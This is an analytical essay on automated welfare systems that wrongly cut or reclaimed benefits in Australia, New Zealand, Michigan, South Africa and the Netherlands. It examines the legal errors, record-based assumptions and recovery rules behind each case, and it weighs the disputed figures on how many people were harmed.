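The same amending Act required DEWR's Secretary, its most senior official, to make a Digital Protections Framework. This set of rules would cover matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias in online employment services. The draft included quality checks on the design of automated processes. DEWR worked on the framework through 2022 and 2023, then delayed it after the Robodebt Royal Commission so that it would match planned government-wide rules. DEWR still had not made the framework in August 2025.

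### From discovery to pause

Outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter pointed out the problem in September 2023. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. The Secretary stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, and the lawyers finalised their advice that September. The Ombudsman does not say that DEWR should have acted at the first warning, when it knew only of a risk. But the draft advice made the risk close to a certainty, and DEWR let the cancellations continue for several more months.

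DEWR made no public announcement in July and did not brief the Commonwealth Ombudsman until 27 November. The Ombudsman learned from a sample letter that Services Australia was still telling job seekers in February 2025 that it might cancel their payment after their next failure.

The 985 unlawful decisions affected 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the same employment services. Almost a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy.

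After the July pause, the software automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments under a different power, section 42AM, which covers people who lose contact with the system and do not do what is needed to reconnect within four weeks. DEWR paused those cancellations on 24 September 2024. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), from a review commissioned by DEWR, also reports 45 cancellations, all between October and December 2024. If these are the same people, the software was still cancelling payments after DEWR had paused both powers. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that it was holding cancellations back manually.

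DEWR chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, about two thirds of the total. DEWR was judging these cases years later from incomplete files, but its findings suggest that a lawful decision would have let many people keep their payment. Services Australia had by then paid 604 people a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each.

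The Ombudsman found the compensation process unfair. DEWR's first letter to the people affected did not say when or why the cancellation had happened. People had to find old information to dispute a refusal, and those who had borrowed money to get by had to claim that loss separately.

### Why the quality checks missed it

DEWR's staff did find faults in the system. In April 2020 its IT team discovered an error that kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long. A second error, which followed policy changes in December 2020, had the same effect, and together the two affected 1,165 people. DEWR fixed both in August and September 2023, but the fixes introduced a third error, which the department found through its regular checks in February 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman says that in all three cases the software did something the department had not intended.

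The automatic cancellations were different because the department did intend them. Before each release, DEWR tested whether the code matched its business rules. Under those rules, cancellation was still automatic when a person had no excuse, so the code would have passed. DEWR's other reviews mostly examined the content of individual decisions and the work of providers, and the Ombudsman saw no evidence that the software tests compared the system with the Act.

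Services Australia's quality check came closer to what was needed, since staff were supposed to ask whether legislation supported each decision. But they assumed the automation was lawful, so a cancellation after an unexcused failure looked correct. The agreement between the two agencies required Services Australia only to supply "case studies" on penalties when DEWR asked for them, and DEWR would have had to suspect a problem before it knew which cases to request. The Ombudsman's guidance tells agencies to base their tests on the legislation itself and to repeat them whenever they modify a system, but nobody had modified this system in April 2022.

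### Deloitte's review and the return of penalties

Deloitte examined the system between December 2024 and June 2025. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) explains that the firm checked whether the coded rules could be traced to law and policy. It did not examine Services Australia's systems or decisions made by people, so the review could not cover the whole path to a cancellation. According to the Ombudsman's summary, Deloitte found that the system had become increasingly unstable, that its logic did not match what the law and policy intended, and that nobody could give assurance about its decisions. ACOSS's *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*, a press release from Australia's main welfare lobby group, quotes the firm as finding that the system imposed penalties "without sufficient safeguards".

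In October 2025 Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR's Secretary for its final report and admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. It had already corrected faulty citations in September and said those changes did not affect its findings. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026. The report's errors do not undermine the finding about section 42AF(2), which rests on the Ombudsman's own investigation and DEWR's admissions, but the broader claim that the system is unstable depends much more on Deloitte's work.

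DEWR accepted all seven of the Ombudsman's recommendations. It conceded that the law had not been translated well enough into decisions and software, either at the launch in 2018 or after the 2022 amendment, and that its checks were "fragmented across legal, policy and operations". In December 2025 the government announced $44 million in funding. The Point (2026), an Australian news site, reported that most of it would go towards human decision-makers. DEWR promised that officials would consider a person's circumstances before cutting or cancelling payments for failure to do the required tasks, and that it would remove automation where the law required it.

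Some penalties returned on 26 October 2026. In *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026), DEWR said it was putting the necessary IT changes, guidance and training in place. Welfare groups objected that the legal problems remained unresolved (The Point, *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards*, 2026). *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) says the restored powers allow payments to be cancelled "without human oversight", which seems to contradict DEWR's promise.

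That may depend on which power is meant. The same campaign group counts more than 80,000 cancellations under the restored rules in a single year before the pause, in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026). There were 985 unlawful decisions under section 42AF(2) in more than two years, so nearly all of those 80,000 cancellations must have been made under other powers.

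### Income apportionment, a misreading that lasted 17 years

Services Australia also got another rule wrong without any amendment to the law. From at least 2003, it and its predecessor spread people's wages evenly across two or more benefit fortnights when the law did not permit it, a practice called income apportionment. *Lessons in lawfulness*, a statement by the Commonwealth Ombudsman (Anderson, 2023), explains that this could put income in the wrong fortnight and so make a payment too high or too low.

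Suppose a $600 payslip covers the last week of one benefit fortnight and the first week of the next, and the person earned all of it in the earlier week. Apportionment would put $300 in each fortnight, although the person earned nothing in the second. The error resembles Robodebt's on a much smaller scale, but apportionment was part of the ordinary payment calculation, so it could underpay a person as easily as it could create a false debt.

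A senator questioned the practice in October 2020, and in February 2021 a tribunal sent two debts back for recalculation. The agencies eventually identified about 13,000 debt reviews and 87,000 potential debts that the practice might have affected. Anderson warned that the number of people affected could be higher, given how many payments were involved and for how long.

An unrelated amendment to social security law ended the unlawful calculations when it took effect on 7 December 2020, within weeks of the senator's question. The 2022 amendment created another error without DEWR noticing.

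The agencies consulted several legal firms about the correct calculation for the earlier years, and the firms' views differed significantly. In August 2023 Anderson recommended asking the Solicitor-General or the Federal Court. So a careful reading of the section would not have been enough for a developer to code the old rule faithfully.

The agencies' written instructions for repairing the damage then narrowed officials' discretion, with no software involved. The law let officials reopen an old decision if there was sufficient reason, but the instructions said they were not expected to reopen old debts on their own initiative. In practice, this meant waiting for the person to ask. Anderson objected that the instructions discouraged officials from considering factors that might justify a review.

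### New Zealand's winter payments

New Zealand passed its Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Act in just over five weeks in 2025. From March 2026 the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) had to check the circumstances of about 330,000 people a year, and it would suspend their assistance if they did not respond in time. Over the following months it wrongly suspended thousands of payments. MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) and the national broadcaster's report, 1News' *Full video* (2026), give the same two main causes.

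One was a gap in the Act. Pensioners who did not return the form were supposed to keep their Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating bills, but the Act contained no clause protecting it. The omission affected 16,270 people on the state or veteran's pension. MSD's review, as quoted in NEWS WIRE's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), blames an "assumption" that the payments to these pensioners "would not be impacted". (NEWS WIRE publishes articles written by AI; its figures agree with MSD's where the two overlap.)

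The software was little to blame for this. An office using only paper would have stopped the same payments if it had followed the Act. When frontline staff questioned the suspensions, they were told that the system was working as the law required, an answer the review calls "technically correct". Comparing the code with the statute would have revealed the problem with the Australian cancellations but not this one, because here the statute's wording did not match what the ministry meant.

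The other cause was a backlog of replies. MSD had expected about a third of respondents to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did, and fewer people than expected used the online forms. Staff could not process the replies fast enough, so some people lost payments after returning everything on time. The backlog led to suspensions for 2,460 people on a main benefit and 11,990 receiving supplementary help, though MSD resolved some of these before the next payment was due. MSD had no central count of the people affected and had to go through 51,000 files individually to find them.

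Software did contribute to the backlog. A fault stopped the emails that told people they had new letters, which added to staff workload. The government had also planned to automate parts of the reviews, according to NEWS WIRE's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026), and a Green MP blamed an "algorithmic decision-making system" with too few people behind it. The main public-sector union instead described a rushed law "processed by real people" after job losses, in Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026). The MP and the union both had political reasons for their emphasis. MSD has not said whether a person or a program applied each suspension, but its review attributes most of the damage to the people who drafted the law and forecast the work.

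## Records that do not mean what the software takes them to mean

During New Zealand's 2026 backlog, people whose forms were waiting for staff to process them looked the same in the ministry's records as people who had never answered. Software can make a similar mistake when it treats a record created for one administrative purpose as proof of something else. The record may be accurate, but several different events can produce the same entry, and the program allows for only one.

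Michigan's unemployment agency built a fraud system on inferences of this kind. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) cost $47 million and went live on 1 October 2013. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion by 2010, and that state auditors found around that time that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. FAST Enterprises designed the software, and a consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, managed the project. CSG recommended automation to change the habits of staff who were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought it too harsh on claimants.

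### From a wage total to a finding of fraud

Five accused claimants sued the two companies and several officials in federal court. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, Judge Lawson (2020) describes how MiDAS worked. Claimants reported to the agency every two weeks, and employers separately reported each worker's pay for the quarter. If someone had received wages and benefits in the same quarter, MiDAS flagged the case as possible fraud.

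The agency asked employers to break the quarterly total down by week. When they did not, MiDAS spread the total evenly across the 13 weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's pay. A hypothetical worker who earned $900 a week for six weeks, then lost the job and received $300 a week in benefits for seven, would appear to have earned about $415 in every week.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. The first question asked whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits. The second asked why they believed they were entitled to the money and offered eight answers. If the claimant chose "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed the claim or reported for them, the program found intentional fraud, even if the claimant had answered no to the first question.

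Claimants who used the online service had 10 days to answer the questionnaire, and those who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, the program recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency. Staff could carry out any step except generating the questionnaire, but they followed the same decision trees as the software. Some findings therefore carried an employee's name but rested on no more evidence than the automatic ones.

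### Why a mismatch cannot show intent

Under Michigan law, fraud required an overpayment caused by an intentional misrepresentation or omission that was material to the claim. A mismatch between two wage records can suggest an overpayment if the wages are assigned to the right weeks, but it can't show the claimant's intent.

The questionnaire allowed for honest mistakes. Claimants could answer that they had reported pay after tax instead of before tax, had not understood how to report earnings, or had thought their employer was reporting for them. If a claimant did not reply, MiDAS ruled out all of these explanations, although Lawson found that it had no way to determine whether anyone had intended to mislead the agency.

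In the formula D, S ⊢ R, the requirement R was to penalise only people who had lied on purpose. The specification S was to make a finding of fraud when records conflicted and the claimant did not reply in time. S could satisfy R only if every such claimant had lied on purpose, which was the domain assumption D.

### Silence from people who never got the question

The US Constitution requires a state to give people notice and a chance to respond before it takes their property. A missed deadline can count against someone only if the question reached them, and MiDAS could not reliably detect whether it had. The system reviewed claims from the previous six years, so many of the people it contacted had stopped receiving benefits long ago. It sent letters to the last address on file. When the post office returned them, the agency did not update MiDAS, which kept sending letters to the same address.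 People who had chosen paperless communication got a generic email telling them to check their account, which did not mention fraud or eligibility.

The decision notices were also confusing. Claimants received two with the same title and form number but often different case numbers, and neither referred to the other. One explained the overpayment, while the other accused the claimant of misleading the agency but gave no reason. Lawson held in a later ruling, *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, that the forms did not adequately tell people that the agency was accusing them of fraud, but left open how much this had affected each plaintiff.

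Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, collected benefits in 2013. Her former employer then told the agency that she had quit, which would make her ineligible. An examiner opened a fraud case in May 2014, and MiDAS posted the questionnaire to her online account. A year later the agency found fraud because she had not replied. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo said she had not known about the accusation, although parts of her testimony suggested that she had received some notice. Even if she saw the questionnaire, her failure to answer it was weak evidence that she had lied about why she left her job.

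The penalty was four times the overpayment, or twice the overpayment for a first finding involving less than $500. Robodebt's penalty was 10%. If the agency reclaimed the invented worker's $2,100 in benefits, the penalty would be $8,400. The agency also charged 1% interest a month on the debt. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, after which the agency could seize their tax refunds and part of their wages. Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the accused, reports in *Automated Stategraft* that the agency treated unappealed findings as final even if the claimant had never received the notice. The agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. The legislature later cut the maximum penalty to 100% of the overpayment.

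### Documents the system could not read

MiDAS also lacked information that claimants had supplied. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a republished Detroit Free Press investigation, describes problems moving records from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, correctly reported in 2013 that he had quit his job, but MiDAS still led to a fraud finding against him. A judge threw out the finding in April 2014, blaming a "glitch". In May 2014, CSG wrote that the original documents behind converted earnings cases were often no longer available.

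MiDAS could also miss new documents. Nathan Gazza faxed his form to the agency, which stored it in a separate scanning system that MiDAS could not read, so he appeared in MiDAS as someone who had not replied.

The state would not confirm that the import had failed, and nobody has established how many records it affected. Complete data would have saved people like Kester and Gazza, but it would not have shown whether anyone else's mistake was deliberate.

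### What each of the published figures counts

The best-known figures about MiDAS describe different groups of cases. In December 2016 the state published a review of findings the computer had made, and the Associated Press (2017) reported a 93% error rate among them. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) covers the second part of the review, and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final results. The 8% and 92% figures come from a February 2016 state audit, summarised in *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (FOX 17, 2016).

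| Figure | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 93% wrong | Findings the computer made without staff, in the first part of the review (more than 20,000 cases) | Associated Press |
| 20,000 people wrongly accused | The same first part of the review | Government Technology |
| 40,000 people | Everyone with a case in the review as of May 2017, whether or not the finding was wrong | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |
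| 85% reversed | 40,195 computer-made findings that nobody had appealed | Michigan Talent Investment Agency |
| 44% reversed | 22,589 findings with staff involvement that nobody had appealed | Michigan Talent Investment Agency |
| Over 60,000 determinations | The 62,784 unappealed findings in the two rows above | Michigan Talent Investment Agency |
| 8% upheld, 92% not | Fraud findings that claimants took to a judge | FOX 17 |

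Writers have often combined these figures wrongly. Kohl applies the 93% rate to all 60,000-plus determinations, which would mean about 58,000 false findings. The final review implies about 44,100, or 70% of the unappealed cases. Kohl and Carr both write that the state wrongly accused 40,000 people, but that number matches the agency's count of everyone under review. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) presents the appeals figure as a "92% error rate". The 92% includes findings that judges modified or sent back, and people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't.

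The final review covered 49,910 people, who had 67,739 cases, including appeals. If the reversed cases were spread among people in the same way as the others, the agency wrongly accused roughly 32,000 people.

The share of findings that the computer made by itself is also uncertain. According to the final review, it was 64% among unappealed cases, but the agency told the federal court that only about 14.8% of all findings might have come from "auto-adjudication". Lawson notes that the parties did not use that term consistently. A case in which an employee only clicked to confirm that no reply had arrived could be counted as auto-adjudicated or not.

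A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. Reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, so the high reversal rates partly measure how often the agency had no evidence of fraud. The state said that in most of the reversed cases people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. It had an interest in saying so, but one would expect this result from a system that treated every unexplained overpayment as fraud. In cases with staff involvement, 72% of the reversals by May 2017 concerned averaged quarterly wages, so even the overpayment was unproven in those cases.

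### Audits, settlements and a new system

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. That November the US Department of Labor reported that Michigan had violated federal law. The agency had judged people to be lying without having staff assess their credibility, had sometimes used estimated wages, and had failed to state clearly what it suspected. In April 2016 the state's Auditor General gave its most serious rating to the agency's failure to gather supporting information and explain its accusations.

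In a 2017 settlement of an earlier federal lawsuit, the agency agreed to review its fraud findings, and that August it announced refunds of more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, Michigan's Court of Claims approved a separate, better-known settlement of $20 million for about 3,000 people who had sued over the harm the accusations caused, an average of about $6,700 each before any legal fees. Carr describes people who had lost homes and cars or gone bankrupt. In the case against the companies, Lawson had refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, partly because people had been through different versions of the process.

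The agency kept using MiDAS with staff making the fraud decisions. A later state audit found that MiDAS had set penalties too low at least half the time, possibly missing $840 million. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that the auditors blamed incorrect programming. In 2023 the state hired Deloitte to build a replacement, which the agency's director hoped to have working by 2025. Kohl puts the estimated cost at $78 million.

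### When a bank deposit counts as income

South Africa's government has also used records to decide who was too poor to support themselves, although this could not be determined from the records. It introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults aged 18 to 59. The grant is now worth R370 a month, about $23, and roughly 8 million people receive it. Applicants must have "insufficient means", which the regulations define as receiving no income or financial support, subject to a threshold of R624 a month.

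The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) uses two automated checks to assess applicants' income. One searches government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. The other uses data from the applicant's bank to see how much money came into the account that month. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), High Court judge Twala explains that the bank check treated every deposit as income, whatever it was for.

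In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley gives temporary loans and money received for someone else as examples of deposits that could count as income. Suppose a woman's brother sends her R700 to pass on to their mother. The deposit exceeds the R624 limit, so the agency refuses her grant for that month, although the money isn't hers. A man who earns R2,000 in cash and does not bank it would pass the same check.

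The databases caused a different error. People stayed on a student-aid database after their support had ended, so a record there showed only that someone had once received support. The applicants in the case, a think tank and a campaign group, cited a 2021 report by a research unit and a Treasury team, which estimated that old unemployment data could lead the state to reject about 35% of eligible claimants. That estimate drew on discussions with officials and predates the current rules, so it is poor evidence of today's error rate. But both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable.

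Claimants also had little chance to correct a mistake, because the regulations barred them from submitting new evidence on appeal. The government conceded in court that this rule was too restrictive.

The fall in grant approvals after the rules changed is weaker evidence about the checks than it seems. Approvals dropped from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, which Gaffley attributes to the new digital process. But the new rules also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350, which would have disqualified many people under any method of checking.

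### What the High Court decided and what the government says

On 23 January 2025 Judge Twala ruled that income means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that financial support means other regular payments that a person has a legal right to receive. Occasional gifts from relatives count as neither. The judge declared the rules authorising both automated checks unconstitutional, along with the online-only application and the ban on new evidence, and ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the threshold.

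Twala accepted that a programme of this size needs protection against fraud, but found that the government was using the checks to save money by excluding eligible people. If that is right, correcting the developers' assumptions would not have been enough to stop the wrongful refusals, because they saved the government money.

The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury's lawyer said that widening the grant could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion, and that the High Court had intruded on the government's power to decide how to spend public money. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the lawyer for SASSA and the social development department predicted "administrative paralysis" if people had to process the system's roughly 15 million applicants. The lawyer defended the monthly checks as a fast way to verify short-term relief, but acknowledged that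 outdated databases could wrongly exclude people. The government said those people could appeal and have the information corrected.

The Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has extended the SRD grant to March 2028 and delayed its plans for a permanent replacement until the judgment.

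The court's decision will affect which of the system's assumptions were false. The government argues that income includes gifts and loans. If so, the bank check correctly counted a gift from a relative, and Twala changed the requirement R. If Twala's reading is correct, the check relied on a false assumption about what deposits are for. The outdated databases are a problem either way, because a person whose student aid has ended is no longer receiving it.

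### What the developers needed to ask, and whom

Both systems relied on the assumption that a record, or the lack of one, could have only one explanation. To find out that this was false, a developer would have had to ask what else could explain each record or gap. The people who created the records or dealt with the claimants were best placed to answer.

| Record | What the system took it to prove | Question for the developer to ask | Who could have answered |
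|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly wage total | Earnings in every week | Which weeks did the person work? | Employers' payroll staff |
| No reply in MiDAS | Intentional fraud | Why might an honest person's reply be missing? | Mailroom staff, claimants and their advisers |
| "I needed the money" | Intentional fraud | What evidence shows that someone lied on purpose? | Agency lawyers and appeal judges |
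| Name in a benefits database | Current financial support | When do you remove people from it? | Staff who maintain the database |
| Bank deposit | Income | Whose money is it, and will there be more? | Applicants and local SASSA staff |

The developers would have needed to ask more than one expert. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the Michigan agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the decision trees and wanted fraud findings to rest on substantial evidence. But he said he had not reviewed whether spreading wages across a quarter was legal. Payroll staff could have explained the wage totals but would have known little about fraud law. The developers also could not safely rely on the agency's approval, even though the vendor later said that MiDAS worked as the state intended.

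Better data could have fixed part of the problem in South Africa, since a database can record when someone's student aid ended. A lawyer would have told Michigan's developers that no field in MiDAS could establish intent. The software could still have flagged conflicting records, but someone would have had to reach the claimant and hear an explanation before the agency could find fraud.

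## What a risk score sets off after it leaves the model

Michigan's system issued findings of fraud by itself. Other systems only give each case a risk score, an estimate of how likely it is to contain an error or fraud, and officials decide what to do about the high ones. A developer can test whether high scores pick out incorrect claims, but that test doesn't measure what happens to a person who receives a wrong score. In the Netherlands, a family could have to repay all the childcare support it had ever received.

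The Dutch government pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, from a third for high-income families to as much as 96% for low-income ones. The tax authority has run this benefit since 2005. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement afterwards, so even an honest family may have to return some money. In 2020 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, counted about 583,000 households on the benefit. A single office within the tax authority awarded and paid the benefit, checked that parents followed the rules and reclaimed overpayments.

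### How the model chose families

The tax authority adopted its "risk classification model" in 2013. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) draws on the data protection authority's findings and government documents to describe the model. The model's developers compared past applications that had turned out correct with others that had not. The model used several dozen risk factors, and an application's risk score was the sum of the points it received for each factor it met. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to an official for review. The model also had a self-learning part, which could change how the model worked without a programmer making the change.

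One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Applicants who were not got higher scores, even though foreign parents who live in the country legally can receive the benefit. The government told Amnesty in August 2021 that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty was right to reject this, because lacking Dutch citizenship raised an applicant's score even when everything else in the application was the same.

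The data protection authority criticised the tax authority's use of nationality in July 2020. The junior finance minister endorsed the regulator's conclusions that month (letter from the Dutch Ministry of Finance, 2021). The regulator then fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it handled data on applicants' dual nationality. According to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, the regulator's chairman called the case an example of unlawful processing "with an algorithm" that violated the right to non-discrimination.

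The officials who reviewed high-scoring applications did not learn why the scores were high. A reviewer who doesn't know that an application stands out for its childcare hours, for example, has to search the whole file instead of just checking the hours, and a thorough search of almost anyone's paperwork may turn up a late payment or a missing signature. The officials also had no way to disregard a score that was high mainly because a parent was foreign.

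The model estimated the risk that an application was inaccurate, a much broader category than fraud. The tax authority described the model as a tool for supervision, not for detecting fraud, although Amnesty points to a 2016 policy document in which supervision included finding abuse. A model trained to find inaccurate applications can perform well by flagging parents who struggle with forms. If it is also trained on the results of reviews, it may flag more people from whichever groups officials have checked most, because that is where they have found the most mistakes.

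### From a high score to a debt

The authority suspended payments to a family as soon as the model selected it, before an official had found anything wrong. Officials then asked for more evidence that the family was entitled to the money. Parents who asked which documents were missing often got no answer. One of Amnesty's sources for this is a 2017 report by the National Ombudsman on the treatment of 232 families.

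The official could label a parent a fraudster for any error, however small. If the childcare contract lacked a signature, or the parents had paid their share of the costs late or not in full, the authority could reclaim all the benefit they had received and stop future payments. Parents could easily end up owing tens of thousands of euros.

Parents with a large debt normally needed to repay it in instalments. But the authority presumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence" if it had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. It did not check the presumption. These parents could not get a payment plan and had to repay the whole debt at once. The €3,000 limit was a shortcut for officials to deal quickly with thousands of requests for payment plans.

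According to a 2024 parliamentary inquiry, the administrative courts knew how severe the results were but failed to prevent them, so families who went to court got little protection.

The authority also had a financial reason to recover large sums, because it had to show that its data-driven methods, including the model, brought in enough money to cover their costs. It could count €10,000 that a family repaid over a missing signature toward that goal, but not money that a family kept after a fair review.

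### The same score with twenty times the loss

Suppose a family received €10,000 in a year and spent all of it on childcare, but lost the invoice for €500 of it. The model selects the family, and an official notices the missing invoice. The table shows what happens next under two recovery rules.

| | Proportionate recovery | All-or-nothing recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | The same | The same |
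| Missing evidence | €500 | €500 |
| Sum recovered | €500 | €10,000 |
| Debt above €3,000 | No | Yes |
| If the official also labels the parent a fraudster | The family may still get a payment plan | The authority presumes intent and refuses a payment plan |

The second rule makes the loss twenty times larger and pushes the debt over the limit at which the authority presumed intent, although the parents behaved the same way in both cases.

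The expected harm from a wrong flag can be written as

H = p × L × u

where p is the chance that staff act on the flag, L is the sum they recover, and u is the chance that nobody later puts the decision right. If staff act on half of such flags and 80% of the resulting decisions stand, proportionate recovery gives 0.5 × €500 × 0.8 = €200 per wrong flag. All-or-nothing recovery gives 0.5 × €10,000 × 0.8 = €4,000.

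Developers usually try to reduce the number of wrong flags. Halving that number would halve the total harm, but under the all-or-nothing rule the harm would still be ten times what the original model would have caused with proportionate recovery. Developers would have to eliminate 95% of the wrong flags to offset the recovery rule. They might not notice the problem, because the authority could record this family's application as incorrect and count the flag as a success.

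The recovery rule also hit poorer families harder. If two families each spend €12,000 on childcare, a poorer family reimbursed at 96% receives €11,520 and a richer one reimbursed at a third receives €4,000. If both contracts lack a signature and the authority reclaims the full benefit, the poorer family owes almost three times as much for the same mistake.

The formula leaves out the harm done by suspending payments. Suspension began when the model selected a family, so a careful official who found nothing wrong could not prevent it. The family in the example receives about €833 a month, so a three-month suspension would withhold €2,500 even if the family kept its full entitlement in the end. L also leaves out evictions and divorces that follow from the debt. Amnesty reports both among the affected families, and repaying the money years later does not undo them.

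In the formula D, S ⊢ R, the specification S was that the model should rank applications by how closely they resembled past incorrect ones. If the requirement R was to recover only the money families were not entitled to, S could satisfy it only if officials treated a high score as a reason to check and reclaimed no more than the family owed. That domain assumption, D, was false. An outside contractor might never have found out, but the programmers worked for the tax authority, whose benefits office handled both the reviews and the recoveries. They were in a better position than most developers to ask how officials used the scores, and people inside the authority had raised the alarm.

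### Families the model never selected

Officials also picked out families without using the model. After a fraud alert, they sometimes searched their databases for everyone of the same nationality. One alert concerned 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, and the authority investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

Other parents lost the benefit along with many families at the same childcare provider. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reported that a daycare centre in Almere complained after half its parents, almost all of them of foreign origin, had their payments stopped. A childminding agency in Eindhoven had discovered in 2016 that the tax authority was keeping parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. Their complaints led to the data protection authority's investigation.

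The tax authority also kept a blacklist of people it suspected of fraud, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*, explains that the authority had no legal basis for processing the personal data on it and that people wrongly listed often suffered badly. The regulator fined the finance ministry €3.7 million over the list. DutchNews (2022) reported that the list included some of the childcare parents and also people who had never claimed the benefit.

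A family could also owe money without being suspected of anything, because the authority paid in advance and calculated the final amount later. Removing citizenship from the model in 2013 would have made its selections fairer but would not have helped families who came to the authority's attention in these other ways. Proportionate recovery would have protected anyone who faced a large debt over a small error, no matter how officials had found them.

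### What the inquiries blamed

A Dutch parliamentary committee investigated the scandal in 2020 and called its report *Unprecedented Injustice*. According to Amnesty, the committee described harsh and heavily automated enforcement from 2011 onwards that took little account of families' circumstances, and a financial incentive to reclaim as much as possible. For years, parents had no real chance of proving their innocence. An advisory committee had already written of "institutional bias" in 2019, according to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens). The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

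A second committee, with stronger powers, then investigated how this could have happened. It covered fraud policy across social security and benefits, and questioned witnesses under oath in 40 hearings. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), blames all three branches of government. The cabinet wrote, and Parliament passed, bad laws that treated mistakes as fraud. Government agencies acted unlawfully, budget cuts and financial targets made the policy harsher, and the courts failed to protect people. The committee also criticised journalists, who had joined MPs in pushing for tougher action on fraud.

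One of the report's six groups of conclusions covers data and risk scores. The committee found that flaws in how agencies used risk profiles made some groups more likely to come under suspicion, which violated their rights to privacy and equal treatment. It also found that "unsubstantiated risk scores" and the sharing of unlawfully processed data had worsened the harm, whose origin it traced to errors in the laws, some of them almost two decades old. Its account of the origin deserves some weight because the committee consisted of MPs, who had little to gain from blaming Parliament.

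Amnesty gives the model much more space because the model is its subject. It concludes that the tax authority's use of the model amounted to racial profiling. But it calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal and does not claim that the model caused all the harm.

These accounts are compatible. The model influenced which families officials examined and made foreign parents more likely to be among them. The law and the authority's recovery policy largely determined how much those families lost. Neither Amnesty nor the 2024 committee gives a percentage for the model's share, and one would be hard to calculate because a family could have a high score, appear on the blacklist and use a daycare centre under suspicion at once.

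### How many families were victims

The compensation figures do not measure how many people the model harmed either. The government at first expected several thousand victims but paid 44,000 people at least €30,000 each. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which concluded that at least 20,000 of them were not victims. NRC relied on seven people closely involved and on internal emails and memos. If its figure is right, the government paid at least €600 million in error.

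The disputed cases depend on whether the tax authority sent parents a "stop letter", which would have given them a chance to respond before it stopped their benefit. The government counted parents as victims if the authority had stopped their benefit without sending one. Officials warned from the beginning that many of these parents had received the letter. The tax authority had records of the letters, but the responsible ministers did not let the compensation staff use them. The Government Audit Service confirmed in 2026 that the records existed and found no reason to doubt their accuracy.

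The finance ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings, but said that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. It said it had chosen to believe parents who reported receiving no letters because people widely assumed the letter records were incomplete. That choice was understandable after the tax authority had spent years disbelieving honest parents, but officials could have checked whether the records were in fact incomplete.

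Subtracting 20,000 from 44,000 does not give a reliable number of victims. A record that the authority sent a letter does not prove that the letter arrived, as Michigan's returned mail showed. A parent who received the letter might still have lost everything over a small error. Some of the 20,000 may therefore have been treated unfairly, even if they did not qualify on the ground the government used.

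### Britain's test on Universal Credit

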